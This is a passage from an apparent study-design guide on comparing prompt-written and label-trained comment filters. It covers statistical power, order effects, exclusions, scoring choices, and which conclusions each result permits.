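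Tests of the secondary outcomes have less power than the test of the primary one. With four secondary outcomes, the first Holm threshold is 0.0125. At that threshold, a study of 100 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, so it could easily miss smaller effects on control or trust. If an earlier test is not significant, the team can still report the averages and intervals for the secondary outcomes, but only as description.

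### Details that can change the result

People may do better with whichever method they use second, because they have learned more about what they want. Suppose this adds 0.06 to the second filter's F1. If everyone started with labels, prompts would appear 0.06 better than they are. If half the participants start with each method, the advantage cancels out. Merker and colleagues balanced the order of their three conditions by assigning two of their 12 participants to each of the six possible orders, and also adjusted for order in the analysis. Tung and colleagues randomized the order, which balances it on average but can leave the orders uneven in a small study.

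Balancing works only if practice helps both methods equally. If labelling first adds 0.10 to a person's later prompt filter, but writing a prompt first adds only 0.02 to their later label filter, the average is still biased towards prompts by 0.04. The team can check for this by comparing only the first filter that each person built. This is less precise, because it compares two groups of about 50 people, but a result very different from the average would suggest that practice helped one method more. Ellis and Huang couldn't make this comparison, because all their participants made lottery choices before writing a prompt.

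In this plan, participants rate their satisfaction with each method as soon as they finish using it, before they see any scores or take the test of understanding. If they had just learned that their prompt filter scored 0.70 and their label filter 0.55, they might rate prompts higher for that reason, and the satisfaction test would partly repeat the F1 test. They rate both methods again after seeing the scores, but the team can't substitute these ratings if the first set fails the satisfaction test.

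Exclusions can matter as much as the choice of test. Of the prompts that Ellis and Huang excluded as uninformative, two were empty and one said only "select A". In a study of filters, leaving such people out would hide one way in which prompts fail. Suppose 5 of 100 participants write an empty prompt, which removes nothing and gets an F1 of zero, while their label filters score 0.55. If prompts improve F1 by an average of 0.09 for the other 95 people, the average gain for everyone is

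(95 × 0.09 − 5 × 0.55)/100 = 0.058.

Excluding the five would raise the gain by more than half. Under the plan, the team keeps them in, along with people who give up partway through, whose filters it scores as they left them. A chatbot may have written any text that people paste in, so the team can disable pasting to avoid having to exclude anyone later.

The team plans to calculate an F1 score for each person and then average the scores. If the team instead calculated a single F1 from everyone's pooled comments, people who wanted many comments removed would have more influence on the result. Both figures are legitimate averages of a kind, so a team that hadn't chosen between them in advance could report the more favourable one.

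The plan also has to list the four items in the satisfaction scale and say that the score is their average. Two items could ask about the work of building the filter and two about the filter itself. If prompts score 0.8 points lower on the first pair and 0.4 points higher on the second, the average difference is −0.2. A team that later dropped the items about the filter would find a loss of 0.8 points, and one that dropped the items about the work would find a gain of 0.4. If the team added the items up instead of averaging them, a loss of 0.5 points on the average would become a loss of two points on the total, so an unchanged margin of 0.5 would be four times as strict.

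### What each result allows the team to claim

A failed satisfaction test does not necessarily show that prompts are appreciably less satisfying. For example, an interval from −0.7 to −0.1 includes losses both larger and smaller than the 0.5 margin, so the result is inconclusive. The team could conclude that the loss is appreciable only if the entire interval were below −0.5.

The F1 test is two-sided, so if F1 is significantly lower with prompts, the team can conclude that labels are more accurate. If the difference is not significant, the team can say only that it did not establish a difference in accuracy. In both cases, the sequence stops before the satisfaction test, and the team reports the satisfaction interval only as description.

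| F1 with prompts | 95% interval for satisfaction | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly higher | Entirely above −0.5 | Prompts produce more accurate filters and are not appreciably less satisfying |
| Significantly higher | Reaches −0.5 or lower | Prompts produce more accurate filters, but may be appreciably less satisfying. If the whole interval is below −0.5, they are |
| Not significantly higher | Entirely above −0.5 | The main claim fails. The satisfaction result can suggest a new study but can't rescue this one |
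| Not significantly higher | Reaches −0.5 or lower | The main claim fails, and the study supports neither part of the case for prompts |
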